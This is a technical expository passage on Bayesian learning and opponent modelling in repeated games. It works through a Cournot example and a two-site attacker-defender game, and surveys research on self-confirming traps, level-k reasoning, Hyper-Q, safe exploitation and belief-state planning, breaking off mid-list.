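The pair $(\alpha, \beta)$ is either $(2,1)$, which is the truth, or $(4,3)$. If the firms know the truth, each produces 2/3 in equilibrium. If they consider the two pairs equally likely, they act on the averages $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 2$, and each produces 1/2. Total output is then 1, and the expected price is $2 - 1 = 1$ under the true pair and $4 - 3 = 1$ under the false one. The firms can't use prices to tell the pairs apart, so if they start with this belief and these outputs, they never change either. The two pairs give the same expected price only when total output is 1, and even odds are the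 only belief under which the firms produce that total in equilibrium, so the game has no other incomplete fixed point.

Both firms happen to benefit from their ignorance in this case. Each earns 1/2 per round, compared with 4/9 at the full-information equilibrium, because their total output of 1 is the monopoly output. But the outcome isn't an equilibrium of the true game, because a firm that knew the truth would produce 3/4 against its rival's 1/2 and earn 9/16.

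This situation resembles *self-confirming equilibrium*, which Fudenberg and Levine introduced in 1993. In a self-confirming equilibrium, players correctly predict what their opponents do at every point that play reaches, but may be wrong about what they would do elsewhere. *Multi-agent Bayesian Learning with Adaptive Strategies* (Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar, 2020) explains that the untested beliefs in its model are instead about the payoffs of unused strategies. In both cases, the error persists because the players' own choices determine what they observe.

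### When learning must succeed, and when small experiments are enough

A fixed point is *globally stable* if learning reaches it with probability 1 from every starting belief and strategy. Wu and colleagues work with sets of fixed points that share a belief, since one belief may have several equilibria. They prove that a globally stable set exists exactly when every fixed point has complete information, meaning that its belief puts probability 1 on the true parameter. An equivalent condition, which is easier to check, is that at every equilibrium under every other belief, the payoffs distinguish the true parameter from at least one parameter with positive probability under that belief.

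The Cournot game fails this test when the belief is at even odds. The two-site game passes it if both players share the belief and move part of the way toward their best responses. If the belief puts the mean loss at $\hat v$, between 1 and 4, at equilibrium the defender leaves A unguarded with probability $2/(\hat v+2)$ and the attacker strikes A with the same probability. The attacker therefore strikes an unguarded A with probability at least 1/9 at every equilibrium, and both players eventually learn $v$.

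Wu and colleagues also study which fixed points are stable under small disturbances when learning can end at more than one. They prove that if learning starts close enough to any complete-information fixed point, beliefs and strategies stay nearby with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The same holds for an incomplete fixed point if its surviving parameters are payoff-equivalent throughout a neighbourhood of $\bar x$ and the strategy rule keeps play inside that neighbourhood. The incomplete Cournot outcome does not meet this condition, since the two parameter pairs give the same expected price only at a total output of exactly 1. If one firm then raises its output by 0.1, the expected price is 0.9 under the true pair and 0.7 under the false one.

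Small experiments of this kind are slow, because parameters that agree at a point make similar predictions near it. If the noise in the price is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the divergence is half the squared difference between the predicted prices. This divergence is 0.22 at the full-information equilibrium but only 0.02 at a total output of 1.1, so the odds against the false pair take about 31 rounds to grow a thousandfold at the equilibrium and about 345 at an output of 1.1.

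Players can also find the right strategies without finding the right parameter. This happens if the surviving parameters give the same payoffs throughout a neighbourhood of $\bar x$ and every player's payoff is concave in its own strategy. Each player's strategy is then a local maximum of its true payoff, and concavity makes it a global maximum. In a zero-sum example from Wu and colleagues, two players choose numbers from 0 to 6, and the difference between their choices affects the payoff only if it exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 3, but the players know only that it is 1, 3 or 5. Play settles at 0 and 2, where the difference is too small to distinguish a threshold of 3 from one of 5. The players may never learn which is correct, but the same strategies are optimal under both.

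*Local exploration*, meaning small random deviations from the current strategy, is therefore enough in games with concave payoffs. The deviations eliminate any parameter that fits only at $\bar x$, and the remaining parameters lead to the right equilibrium. Without concavity, a much better strategy may lie far away in a region where the remaining parameters predict different payoffs, and only an experiment there can reveal it. In games with finitely many actions, local exploration is always enough, because a tiny change to a mixed strategy can give every action some probability.

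### The trap in the two-site game

Now suppose the attacker does not adapt and strikes each site half the time. The defender knows this and still considers the two values of A equally likely. If it guards A, it loses 2 whenever the attacker hits B, or 1.0 per round on average. If it guards B, it loses an average of $v/2$ per round, which is either 2.0 or 0.5, so it expects to lose 1.25. It therefore guards A. Strikes on A then do no damage whatever A's value, so the defender's beliefs about $v$ never change and it guards A forever. If $v$ is 1, it loses an average of 1.0 per round, although guarding B would reduce that to 0.5.

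The defender applies Bayes' rule correctly and always chooses the action with the lower expected loss for the current round. The same thing happens for any prior that gives the high value a probability above 1/3, because the expected loss from guarding B is then more than 1.0.

A more optimistic prior reduces the danger without removing it. A defender who starts with a probability of 0.3 that $v$ is 4 expects to lose 0.95 per round by guarding B, so it guards B and begins to see unguarded hits on A. If the first causes a loss of 5, the probability rises to 0.63 and the defender moves to A for good. More generally, it moves as soon as damaging hits outnumber harmless ones. If $v$ is 1, the chance that it ever moves is 1/4. This is the worst case, because a martingale that stays above zero can quadruple with a probability of at most 1/4. The defender can settle on the wrong target only if $v$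 is 1, because if $v$ is 4 it is certain to end up guarding A, which is correct against this attacker.

The defender can escape this trap by exploring occasionally. If it guards B in one round out of a hundred, it sees an unguarded hit on A about once in 200 rounds. A single harmless hit lowers the probability of the high value from 0.5 to 0.2 and the expected loss from guarding B to 0.8, so the defender switches to B and begins to learn quickly. Whether exploring is worthwhile depends on how many rounds remain. An attacker who adapts may also end the trap by accident, though the defender would first suffer losses on B. The attacker would notice the permanent guard on A and strike only B, which would draw the defender to B. The attacker's later strikes on A would then provide the missing evidence about A's value.

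### Risk-averse players and an unknown distribution of types

Harsanyi's players do not know one another's types, but they do know the probabilities of the lottery that assigns them. Tao and Xu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution*, drop the second assumption. In each round, a lottery with a fixed but unknown parameter $\zeta$ independently draws a new profile of types $z_t$. Each player sees its own type and acts. All the types then become public, and each player $i$ updates its own belief:

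$$b_{t+1,i}(\zeta) = \frac{g(z_t;\zeta)\,b_{t,i}(\zeta)}{\int g(z_t;\zeta')\,b_{t,i}(\zeta')\,d\zeta'},$$

where $g(z;\zeta)$ is the probability density of the type profile. The players may start with different priors, although everyone knows everyone else's prior and attitude to risk.

Each player is uncertain both about the types its rivals have drawn this round and about $\zeta$ itself. More data reduce only the uncertainty about $\zeta$. Tao and Xu let players treat the two differently by minimizing a nested measure of risk:

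$$\min_{a_i}\; \rho^{\text{ep}}_{b_{t,i}}\Big(\rho^{\text{al}}_{\zeta}\big(\text{loss of player } i\big)\Big).$$

The inner measure $\rho^{\text{al}}$ evaluates the risk from rivals' types for a given $\zeta$, and the outer measure $\rho^{\text{ep}}$ evaluates the risk from not knowing $\zeta$. Either may be an ordinary average or a more cautious measure such as *conditional value-at-risk*, the average loss over the worst cases, which make up a chosen fraction of all cases.

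The same nested measure would make the two-site trap cover a wider range of beliefs. Suppose the defender averages over the damage as before but judges its uncertainty about $v$ by the worst half of its belief. At even odds, guarding B then counts as a loss of 2.0 instead of 1.25. The defender avoids B whenever the probability of the high value is above 1/6, whereas a risk-neutral defender avoids it only above 1/3. This trap cannot arise in Tao and Xu's own model, because all types become public whatever the players do.

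They also analyse a simpler version in which each player first averages over $\zeta$ to get a single predictive distribution of types, then applies one risk measure to it. This version is easier to simulate because the player can draw its rivals' types directly, without first drawing $\zeta$. The two versions can give different equilibria even for risk-neutral players, because a player treats its own current type as further evidence about $\zeta$ in the simpler version but not in the nested one.

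Both versions have an equilibrium in pure strategies if each player's loss is strongly convex in its own action and the type distributions and risk measures meet certain continuity conditions. The equilibrium is unique if each player's own action affects its marginal loss more strongly than its rivals' actions do. For risk-neutral firms that compete on price with linear demand, the equilibrium is unique if the combined effect of rivals' prices on a firm's demand is less than twice the effect of its own price. Risk aversion about rivals' costs makes this sufficient condition harder to meet. These results don't cover the two-site game, where the loss is linear in the probability of guarding A and no pure equilibrium exists.

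Tao and Xu also bound the error after a finite number of rounds. Let $f_t$ be the equilibrium strategies in round $t$ and $f^*$ those under the true distribution. For any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, and for all sufficiently large $t$,

$$\Pr\left(\lVert f_t - f^*\rVert \le \frac{C(\varepsilon)}{\sqrt{t-1}}\right) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

in the standard case, so halving the bound takes about four times as many rounds. The result rests on an assumption that the players' beliefs concentrate around the true $\zeta$ at a corresponding rate, which earlier work establishes under its own conditions. Wu and colleagues get exponential learning because their finite list leaves gaps between the parameters, whereas $\zeta$ can vary continuously and has close neighbours that are hard to rule out. On the other hand, their result describes only the long run and gives no error bound for any particular round.

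### Public beliefs among adversaries

Wu and colleagues assume that a platform sees everyone's strategies and payoffs and that everyone accepts the platform's belief. This is plausible for drivers who use the same navigation app, but it is a very strong assumption for adversaries, as is Tao and Xu's assumption that every player's type is publicly announced after each round.

Players in a conflict usually see different things. Suppose the attacker in the two-site game strikes A, gains nothing, and cannot see where the guard was. If it believes that the defender guards each site half the time, its probability that A is valuable falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The defender knows where the guard was, so its probability stays at 0.5 if the guard was at A and falls to 0.2 if not. After a single round, the two players no longer share a belief. Agents with private beliefs can exchange messages over a network,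 but some messages may be false.

An attacker would also have little reason to contribute to an honest platform, since in the one-round version of the game it gains most when it alone knows $v$. Even among players willing to share, one who experiments bears any loss alone while everyone gets the information, and Wu and colleagues leave open when a self-interested player would experiment. The players in both models also consider only the current round, which rules out an attacker who avoids A for a while to keep the defender ignorant of its value.

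The best-response rules also require each player to know its opponents' strategies. A defender sees which sites the attacker strikes, but not the probabilities behind those choices. Six strikes on A and four on B could come from an attacker who chooses each site with equal probability, one who favours A, or one who reacts to where the guard stood the day before.

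## Beliefs about the opponent, and the risk of acting on them

The simplest opponent model is an attacker who strikes A with the same probability $q$ in every round, whatever has happened before. The defender doesn't know $q$ but can hold a belief about it and update that belief from the attacker's past targets.

### Counting with a prior

A *Dirichlet prior* reduces this update to counting. The defender gives each of the opponent's actions $b_j$ a starting count $\alpha_j$, as if it had already seen that action $\alpha_j$ times. If the opponent then chooses $b_j$ a total of $h_j$ times, Bayes' rule yields another Dirichlet distribution with counts $\alpha_j + h_j$, and the forecast probability of the action is

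$$p(b_j) = \frac{\alpha_j + h_j}{\sum_k (\alpha_k + h_k)}.$$

If the starting counts are zero, this is the frequency that fictitious play uses, so the method is fictitious play with a prior. Starting counts of 1 for each site make every value of $q$ equally likely at first. Six strikes on A and four on B raise the counts to 7 and 5, so the defender forecasts a strike on A with probability 7/12, or about 0.58. The standard deviation of its belief is 0.14, so the defender is still quite uncertain about $q$ after ten rounds.

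The expected loss in a single round depends only on the mean of this belief. With a mean of 0.58, the defender should guard A if $v$ is 4, because the mean is above the threshold of 1/3, and B if $v$ is 1, because the mean is below the threshold of 2/3.

Old counts become misleading when the attacker changes its habits. One remedy is for the defender to multiply all the counts by a *forget factor* $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 before adding each new observation. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the counts eventually sum to about 5, so the forecast rests on roughly the last five rounds. The forecast adapts quickly to changes but never becomes precise. If the attacker always strikes each site half the time, the forecast keeps varying around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.17.

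### Forecasts inside Q-learning

Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning under Threats*, put this kind of forecast inside Q-learning. Their *threatened Markov decision process* is a stochastic game from one player's point of view, with the addition of a forecast $p(b \mid s)$, the probability that the opponent will choose action $b$ in state $s$. In each state, the agent keeps a value for every pair of its own action $a$ and the opponent's action $b$, and updates it by

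$$Q(s,a,b) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,b) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} \sum_{b'} p(b' \mid s')\,Q(s',a',b')\Big].$$

The agent then averages $Q(s,a,b)$ over the forecast and usually picks the action with the highest average. In the two-site game, if the attacker changed its habits, the losses in the agent's table would stay correct and only the forecast would have to adapt. In a game with several states, the table can also become outdated, because it includes future values that the agent computed from older forecasts.

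Gallego and colleagues prove that the update is a contraction, which means that each application shrinks the remaining error by at least a fixed factor on average. The values therefore converge if the opponent's strategy is fixed. The proof doesn't cover an opponent who learns, so the evidence for that case comes from simulations. One simulation used a stag hunt, a game where both players do best by cooperating but a player who cooperates alone does poorly. Two ordinary Q-learners kept drifting between the good and the bad equilibrium. When one of them forecast the other's moves, both settled on the good equilibrium.

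The agent's forecast must be able to represent the rule its opponent follows. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Gallego and colleagues matched their agent with an opponent playing tit-for-tat, which copies the agent's previous move. An agent that forecast from the overall frequencies of the opponent's past moves ended up in mutual defection. When the state included the previous round's actions, the agent learned to cooperate.

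### Opponents who forecast too

In another of their experiments, the adversary forecasts which of two boxes the agent will choose, using a weighted average of the agent's past choices. It always hides a reward of 50 in the box that the agent has been choosing less and a penalty of 50 in the other. An ordinary Q-learner averaged about −20 per round. An agent that counted the adversary's choices with a forget factor of 0.8 averaged about 0, and one that modelled the adversary as a forecaster averaged about 40.

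The most successful agent used *level-k reasoning*. A level-0 player ignores its opponent's strategy, a level-1 player assumes that its opponent is at level 0, a level-2 player assumes level 1, and so on. A level-2 defender keeps an estimate of the attacker's value table alongside its own table. After each round, it updates that estimate, assuming that the attacker forecasts the defender's actions by counting. It then forecasts the attacker's next action from the estimate and uses that forecast to update its own table. Each further level adds a table, so time and memory grow in proportion to $k$.

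To update the attacker's table, the defender must observe the attacker's rewards or assume them. Inferring them from the attacker's choices is a separate and harder problem. In the box game, the researchers assumed that the adversary gained whatever the agent lost, and rescaling those gains made little difference. The method also tolerated some error in the model, since the agent modeled the adversary as a Q-learner and it wasn't one. But this adversary never randomized, and anyone who knew its rule could have won 50 every round.

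Reasoning at a higher level does not always help. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2019), in *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning*, found that a level-3 agent exploited a level-2 opponent but failed against a level-1 opponent, because its model of the opponent was too sophisticated. They therefore gave the agent a belief about the opponent's level. The agent runs several opponent models, adds 1 to the count of every model that correctly predicted the opponent's latest action, and weights the models by their counts. It put most of the weight on the correct level.

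This rule favors the better model less strongly than Bayes' rule applied to a list of models. If one model predicts 60% of the opponent's actions correctly and another predicts 40%, their weights settle near 0.6 and 0.4, whereas Bayes' rule would normally put almost all the probability on the better one.

Gallego and colleagues also tested the agents in Chicken, where each player wants the other to yield and both lose 4 if neither does. A level-2 agent got WoLF-PHC, a learner that adapts faster when it is losing, to yield. When the level-2 agent played LOQA, an algorithm that chooses its strategy partly to steer what its opponent learns, each expected the other to yield, so both kept losing 4. The agent with a belief over models recognized that LOQA would not yield, so it yielded and lost only 2.

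Gallego and colleagues compared this agent with MBOM, an earlier method that also mixes opponent models of several levels, in matching pennies, where equilibrium play earns zero on average. Both earned 0.45 per round against a fixed opponent. Against a simple learner, their agent earned 0.42 and MBOM earned 0.37. Against an opponent that reasoned about the agent, their agent earned 0.86 and MBOM earned 0.14. These are very small games, and the agent sees its opponent's actions and rewards after every round.

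### Hyper-Q

An agent with a good forecast of the next move may still overlook how its own play will change the opponent's strategy later. Tesauro (2003), in *Hyper-Q Learning of Mixed Strategies in Multi-Player Normal Form Games*, deals with this by treating the opponent's estimated mixed strategy $y$ as part of the state and the agent's own mixed strategy $x$ as its action. In a game with a single state, the update is

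$$Q(y,x) \leftarrow Q(y,x) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{x'} Q(y',x') - Q(y,x)\right],$$

where $y'$ is the estimate after the round. A Hyper-Q defender could learn, for example, that guarding A heavily pushes the attacker toward B over the following rounds, and it could prepare for that.

The problem becomes an ordinary single-agent one if the opponent's next strategy depends only on the current $x$ and $y$ and the agent can observe $y$ accurately. Q-learning's usual convergence proof then applies in principle, but it doesn't if the opponent has a longer memory. The table is also large, even for a game with three actions. For rock–paper–scissors, Tesauro divided each player's mixed strategies into a grid of 325 points, which gave 105,625 entries.

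The opponent's mixed strategy is normally hidden, so Tesauro compared two ways of estimating it from past actions. An exponential moving average shifts the estimate by a fraction $\mu$ toward each new action, much as counting with a forget factor does. The Bayesian method instead assigns a probability to every grid point:

$$P(y \mid H) \propto P(y) \prod_k y_{a_k}^{\,w_k}, \qquad w_k = 1 - \mu(t-k).$$

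Here $H$ is the history, $y_{a_k}$ is the probability that strategy $y$ assigns to the action in round $k$, and $w_k$ reduces the weight of older rounds. With $\mu = 0.005$, an action from 100 rounds ago counts half as much as the latest one, and an action from 200 rounds ago no longer counts. The learner then chooses the $x$ that maximizes the average of $Q(y,x)$ over this belief.

Tesauro tested both methods against two adaptive opponents. One had access to the learner's exact mixed strategy and kept adjusting its own strategy to earn more against the learner. The Bayesian learner earned the least early on but later clearly outperformed the moving average and came close to a learner that was given the opponent's true strategy. The Bayesian learner's average profit was still below 0.04 per round after more than a million rounds. The other opponent learned only from its own actions and rewards.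 Against it, the Bayesian learner beat even the learner with perfect information, which Tesauro could not explain.

Better estimates of the opponent may account for only part of the Bayesian version's advantage. Each round, it updates many table entries in proportion to their probability, while the other versions update only one. Tesauro suggests this is probably why its value errors are smaller.

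### Known opponents who change without notice

A defender may have records of several gangs without knowing which one it faces today. Updating a belief over this short list can be much faster than learning a strategy from scratch. Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers (2017), in *Towards a Fast Detection of Opponents in Repeated Stochastic Games*, use this idea in an algorithm called Bayes-Pepper. Before play, the algorithm learns a strategy against each known opponent and records the rewards and moves to expect when it uses each strategy against each opponent. It then updates its belief from the total reward after each game and from the observed moves during a game, so it can change strategy before the game ends.

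The researchers tested Bayes-Pepper on a small grid with a nearby reward of 5 and a farther one of 17. One opponent usually blocked the way to the larger reward, while the other ignored the agent. A new opponent, drawn at random, arrived every five to ten games without notice. Over 150 games, Bayes-Pepper averaged 5.44 per game, compared with 2.33 for Pepper, which learns without a library, and 8.48 for a player that always knew which opponent it faced. The library thus closed about half the gap between Pepper and the informed player. Pepper had no training before play, but even the best fixed strategy they trained in advance averaged only 3.02.

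Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers, in *Learning against sequential opponents in repeated stochastic games*, remove the need for training against each opponent. Their agent considers a friend who maximizes its reward, a foe who minimizes it, and a third type that follows the observed frequencies. Between games, it moves its belief $b_k$ part of the way back to the prior $P$:

$$b_{k+1}(h) = \sigma\, b_k(h) + (1-\sigma)\,P(h),$$

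where $\sigma$ is the probability that the opponent has not changed. In a test where a foe replaced a friend at game 11, the belief shifted at that game. The agent had a head start, since its model of the timing already expected a change after about ten games. In a longer test it needed about 100 games to learn the environment, after which it earned about as much per game as a player who always knew the opponent.

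The return to the prior prevents overconfidence. Suppose one gang strikes A 80% of the time and another 20%. After 20 typical rounds with the first gang, plain Bayesian odds in its favour are $4^{12}$, or about 17 million to one. If the second gang then takes over, the defender needs about another 20 rounds to return to even odds. If the defender instead moves its belief 5% of the way back to even odds after every round, the odds at the start of a round never exceed 39 to 1, and a few rounds can reverse them.

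### Why the most probable opponent can mislead

A real opponent may not match any single entry in the library. *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) points out that a posterior over a library can converge on one strategy even if a mixture of the strategies describes the opponent exactly. Suppose an attacker strikes A 60% of the time and the library contains only the two gangs. A mixture with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 would match the attacker exactly, but Bayes' rule is applied here as if a single gang produced the whole history, so the posterior eventually converges on the 80% gang. If $v$ is 1, the defender then guards A and loses 0.8 per round, but would lose only 0.6 by guarding B. The paper proposes estimating the mixture weights instead.

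Hidden information makes an opponent harder to model because a player often never learns what the opponent knew when it acted. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) shows that existing methods may not converge to the opponent's true strategy, even if that strategy never changes, the prior is correct and play continues forever. The paper's own algorithm does converge if the observations are informative enough.

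Responding to the most probable opponent can be a mistake even when the defender's belief is correct. Suppose $v$ is 4 and the defender assigns probability 0.6 to an attacker who always strikes B and 0.4 to one who always strikes A. Responding to the more likely attacker means guarding B, which has an expected loss of 1.6, but guarding A has an expected loss of only 1.2.

*Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing a strategy in a chase on a grid. Two pursuers had nine strategies, each trained against an evader of a different reasoning level. Some controllers learned to identify the evader's level and play the matching response, while another learned by reinforcement which strategy to use at each step. The reinforcement learner's return was 11.2% higher than the best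 identifier's and 19.8% higher than that of an identifier trained only offline. Late in the chase, the reinforcement learner chose the matching response no more often than random selection would have.

Misidentification was only part of the reason. Kalanther and colleagues revealed the evader's true level partway through a chase and switched to the matching response. The return fell quickly as the switch came later, eventually dropping below the reinforcement learner's. Each response had trained on chases that it played from the start, so it could perform poorly from positions that other strategies had produced.

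### The price of trusting a forecast

Suppose the defender now knows that $v$ is 4 and forecasts that 70% of strikes will be on A. The best response to this forecast is to guard A every time, but an attacker who notices can switch to B.

| Defender's strategy | Average loss if the forecast holds | Worst-case average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always guard A | 0.60 | 2.00 |
| Guard A with probability 0.75 | 1.15 | 1.50 |
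| Minimax: guard A with probability 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The middle strategy plays the best response a quarter of the time and the minimax strategy otherwise. If the best response is played with probability $\lambda$, the loss is $1.33 - 0.73\lambda$ when the forecast is correct and $1.33 + 0.67\lambda$ in the worst case.

*Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (Li, Handina and colleagues, 2024) proves that a player who uses a forecast of the opponent's behaviour cannot avoid some trade-off between missed opportunity and risk. Both measure how far a strategy falls short of the best response to the opponent's true behaviour. *Missed opportunity* is the largest shortfall when the forecast is right, and *risk* is the largest shortfall when the forecast may be wrong by any amount.

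Their proof uses matching pennies, in which a player wins 1 if its coin matches the opponent's and loses 1 otherwise. Suppose the player's missed opportunity is at most $1-\lambda$. If the forecast is that the opponent will always play tails, the best response earns 1 against that forecast, while showing heads with probability $x$ earns $1-2x$, so $2x$ can be at most $1-\lambda$. If the opponent instead always plays heads, the player earns $2x-1$ when it could have earned 1, a shortfall of $2-2x$, which is at least $1+\lambda$. Missed opportunity and risk therefore add up to at least 2, however the player uses its forecast. Mixing the best response and the minimax strategy with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ achieves exactly 2, so no strategy can improve on this mixture in one measure without doing worse in the other.

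The result extends to larger games whose value is zero and in which the opponent may use any mixed strategy. If the largest payoff is $\alpha$, the same mixture misses at most $(1-\lambda)\alpha$ and risks at most $(1+\lambda)\alpha$. In some of these games, no strategy does better. The two-site game's value isn't zero, so this exact result doesn't apply to it.

In stochastic games, Li and colleagues instead combine two sets of action values, one computed from the forecast and one from the worst case. Their upper and lower bounds have the same form but differ by constants, which are about 411 for missed opportunity and 138 for risk when the discount factor is 0.9 and the game's value is zero. The bounds therefore leave the actual size of the trade-off very uncertain.

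The theorems do not determine how much to trust a forecast. Suppose the defender in the two-site game thinks that its forecast holds with probability $c$ and that otherwise the attacker will play a best response to the defender's strategy. The expected loss changes by $-0.73c + 0.67(1-c)$ per unit of $\lambda$, so the defender should always guard A if $c$ is above 0.48 and play minimax if it is below. The strategy in the middle of the table makes sense only for a defender that has set a limit on its worst-case loss.

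### Opponents who exploit the forecast

An attacker who knows that the defender best-responds to past frequencies can do even more damage than the table suggests. With $v = 4$, the defender guards A whenever more than a third of past strikes were on A. The attacker can keep the same count, strike B while the share is above a third, and strike A when it falls below. The share stays close to a third and every strike finds its site open, so the defender loses an average of

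$$\tfrac13 \times 4 + \tfrac23 \times 2 = \tfrac83$$

per round, twice the minimax loss. Its estimate of the attacker's frequencies is correct throughout. What fails is the assumption that the attacker chooses independently of where the guard will be. A defender who randomizes can avoid this, and some learning algorithms keep regret low against any opponent.

Exploiting a weakness can also teach the opponent to correct it. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) gives the example of Libratus, a poker program that, between sessions, computed new responses to the bet sizes its opponents had used most. A player has to use a trick to find out whether it works, and each use gives the opponent a chance to learn. The trick's past success rate can therefore overstate its chance of working again.

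One way to limit the damage is to check a strategy before using it. *StratFormer* (2026) defines a strategy's *exploitability* as the extra payoff, beyond the equilibrium value, that an opponent can get by responding to it optimally. In the two-site game, this is 2/3 for always guarding A and 1/6 for guarding it with probability 0.75. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, set a budget for exploitability and proceed in three steps:

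1. The agent tracks how often the opponent takes each kind of action, and treats a frequency as a weakness only when a confidence interval lies clearly away from the equilibrium frequency. Its opponent model uses the end of the interval nearest to equilibrium, so it tends to understate the weakness.
2. It computes a *restricted Nash response*, which is optimal if the opponent follows the model with some probability and otherwise plays freely. The calculation with $c$ above is a small example.
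3. It computes the best possible reply to the complete strategy and plays the strategy only if its exploitability is within the budget. If not, it tries a strategy that relies less on the model.

The check in the last step does not use the opponent model, so an error in the model can reduce the agent's profit but cannot push the agent's expected loss past the budget, even if the opponent knows the agent's strategy. The check requires that the agent know the payoffs and that the game be small enough to compute an exact best reply.

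In Leduc hold'em, a very small form of poker, the agent had a budget of 0.15 chips per hand and played 800 hands against each of 24 flawed opponents. By the end it was earning 0.209 chips per hand more than equilibrium play, about 18% of what a player who knew each opponent's strategy could have gained. An agent that half the time played the full best response to the same model gained slightly more, 0.227 chips per hand, but its exploitability reached 2.04.

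Li and Huang also tested the agent against an opponent that manipulated the agent's belief by first showing a large weakness, then switching to the best reply once the agent tried to exploit it. The agent lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand with the budget and 1.25 without it.

Because the agent is cautious, it misses many opportunities. It needs about 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10%, and 800 hands supply only tens for each kind of decision. Among 12 opponents whose errors were small and spread over many decisions, the agent found something to exploit in 1 after 800 hands, 5 after 2,400 and 7 after 5,000. In a larger version of the game, three opponents made blunders worth at least 1.3 chips per hand to a player who knew about them. The agent gained nothing from any of these blunders in 800 hands, because play so rarely reached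 the situation where the opponent made them.

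## Planning with both beliefs and the value of exploring

The defender in the earlier trap faces evenly split strikes and starts at even odds about A's value. It never leaves A because it considers only the current round. A defender that plans ahead can work out whether to guard B once to learn about A.

Guarding B for one round adds 0.25 to the defender's expected loss in that round. Half the time the attacker strikes B, and the defender learns nothing about A. A quarter of the time a strike on A does damage, and the defender goes back to guarding A. In the remaining quarter the strike on A is harmless, which lowers the expected loss from guarding B to 0.8, so the defender expects to lose 0.2 less in every later round by continuing to guard B. Guarding B once therefore reduces the expected loss in each later round by 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, which outweighs the initial 0.25 if more than five rounds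 remain afterward.

This slightly understates the value of exploring, because it assumes the defender never switches again. A defender who stays at B keeps seeing unguarded strikes on A and can return to A if they start doing damage. Working backwards from the last round accounts for those later decisions. The experiment then loses 0.007 on average when four rounds follow it and gains 0.063 when five do.

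### One state that holds both beliefs

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, extend this kind of planning to agents who don't know how the others will play either. They make the agent's beliefs part of the state of the game. The resulting *belief state* is

$$b = \langle P_M, P_S, s, h \rangle.$$

$P_M$ is a belief over models of the game (its rewards and transition probabilities), and $P_S$ is a belief over the other agents' strategies. The physical state is $s$, and $h$ is the part of the history the agent needs to predict the other agents' actions. If an opponent may react to the last two rounds, $h$ must contain those rounds. If the agent assumes that its opponent always uses the same mixed strategy, as in fictitious play, $h$ can be empty.

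Suppose the agents take the joint action $a$, which leads to rewards $r$ and a new state $t$. Agent $i$ sees all of this and applies Bayes' rule twice:

$$P_M'(m) \propto \Pr(t, r \mid s, a, m)\,P_M(m), \qquad P_S'(\sigma_{-i}) \propto \Pr(a_{-i} \mid s, h, \sigma_{-i})\,P_S(\sigma_{-i}).$$

Keeping the two beliefs separate is convenient, but it means that the others' actions change only $P_S$. If an attacker knows $v$, its choice of target may reveal something about $v$, and the separate beliefs cannot capture this.

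The value of an action $a_i$ then satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of acting now through the value of the situation that follows:

$$Q(a_i, b) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \Pr(a_{-i} \mid b) \sum_t \Pr(t \mid a, b) \sum_r \Pr(r \mid a, b)\,\big[r_i + \gamma V(b')\big], \qquad V(b) = \max_{a_i} Q(a_i, b).$$

An action earns the immediate reward $r_i$ and affects later rewards through the next belief state $b'$. The outcome changes $P_M$, so testing an uncertain payoff can improve later choices. The other agents' actions change $P_S$, so a move also has value if it leads to a situation where their actions reveal more about their strategies. The agent's own action becomes part of $h$, so it may also change what the others do next.

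Suppose that the attacker always strikes the site that was unguarded the day before. A defender who is sure of this would alternate between the sites and lose nothing. The defender can find that plan only if $h$ includes yesterday's guard position and $P_S$ gives some probability to attackers who react to it.

An agent that always picks the action with the highest $Q$ explores exactly as much as its prior justifies, with no separate rule for exploration. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example with two slot machines and three pulls. One machine pays 1 with a known probability of one half. The other pays 1 with an unknown probability, and all values are equally likely at first. Both machines have the same expected payoff for a single pull. Over three pulls, the best plan starts with the unknown machine and earns 1.667 on average, compared with 1.5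 from the known machine alone, so the information is worth 1/6.

Garrido-Merchán points out that with several agents, an agent's action also reveals information to the others, which harms the agent if they can use it. The Bellman equation includes this harm only if $P_S$ allows for opponents who learn.

The plan is optimal on average over the prior, but that doesn't guarantee good play in the actual game. With a bad prior or unlucky early results, an agent can stop exploring while its beliefs are still wrong. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier accept this risk to avoid heavy losses.

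### Two ways to approximate the plan

The backward calculation for the trap was easy because the attacker's strategy was known and the defender's belief depended on a single count, damaging hits minus harmless ones. In general, beliefs form a continuous space with many dimensions. Hoang and Low (2013), in *A General Framework for Interacting Bayes-Optimally with Self-Interested Agents*, show how quickly the work of exact planning grows even if the agent knows all the payoffs and needs to learn only about its opponent. A plan must specify a first action and then a further plan for each thing the opponent might do. With one state and two actions per player, there are 2 plans for one round, 8 for two, 128 for three, 32,768 for four and about 2.1 billion for five. A planner can discard plans that are never best, but the number it may have to consider still grows doubly exponentially. Hoang and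 Low therefore compute good plans only for a sample of the beliefs the agent might reach.

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier use two cheaper approximations. The first, *one-step lookahead*, considers every belief state that could follow the next action but assumes that the agent learns nothing after that. In a game with a single state, the agent would then repeat one action forever, so the value of a successor belief is simple:

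$$V_m(b') = \frac{\max_{a_i} \mathbb{E}[r_i \mid a_i, b']}{1-\gamma}.$$

This is the five-round calculation with discounting instead of a fixed end. The defender looks at A if $0.05\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ exceeds 0.25, which requires a discount factor $\gamma$ above 5/6.

The second approximation uses the *value of perfect information*, an upper limit on what an experiment could be worth. The agent proceeds as follows:

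1. It samples a few models from $P_M$ (five in the experiments).
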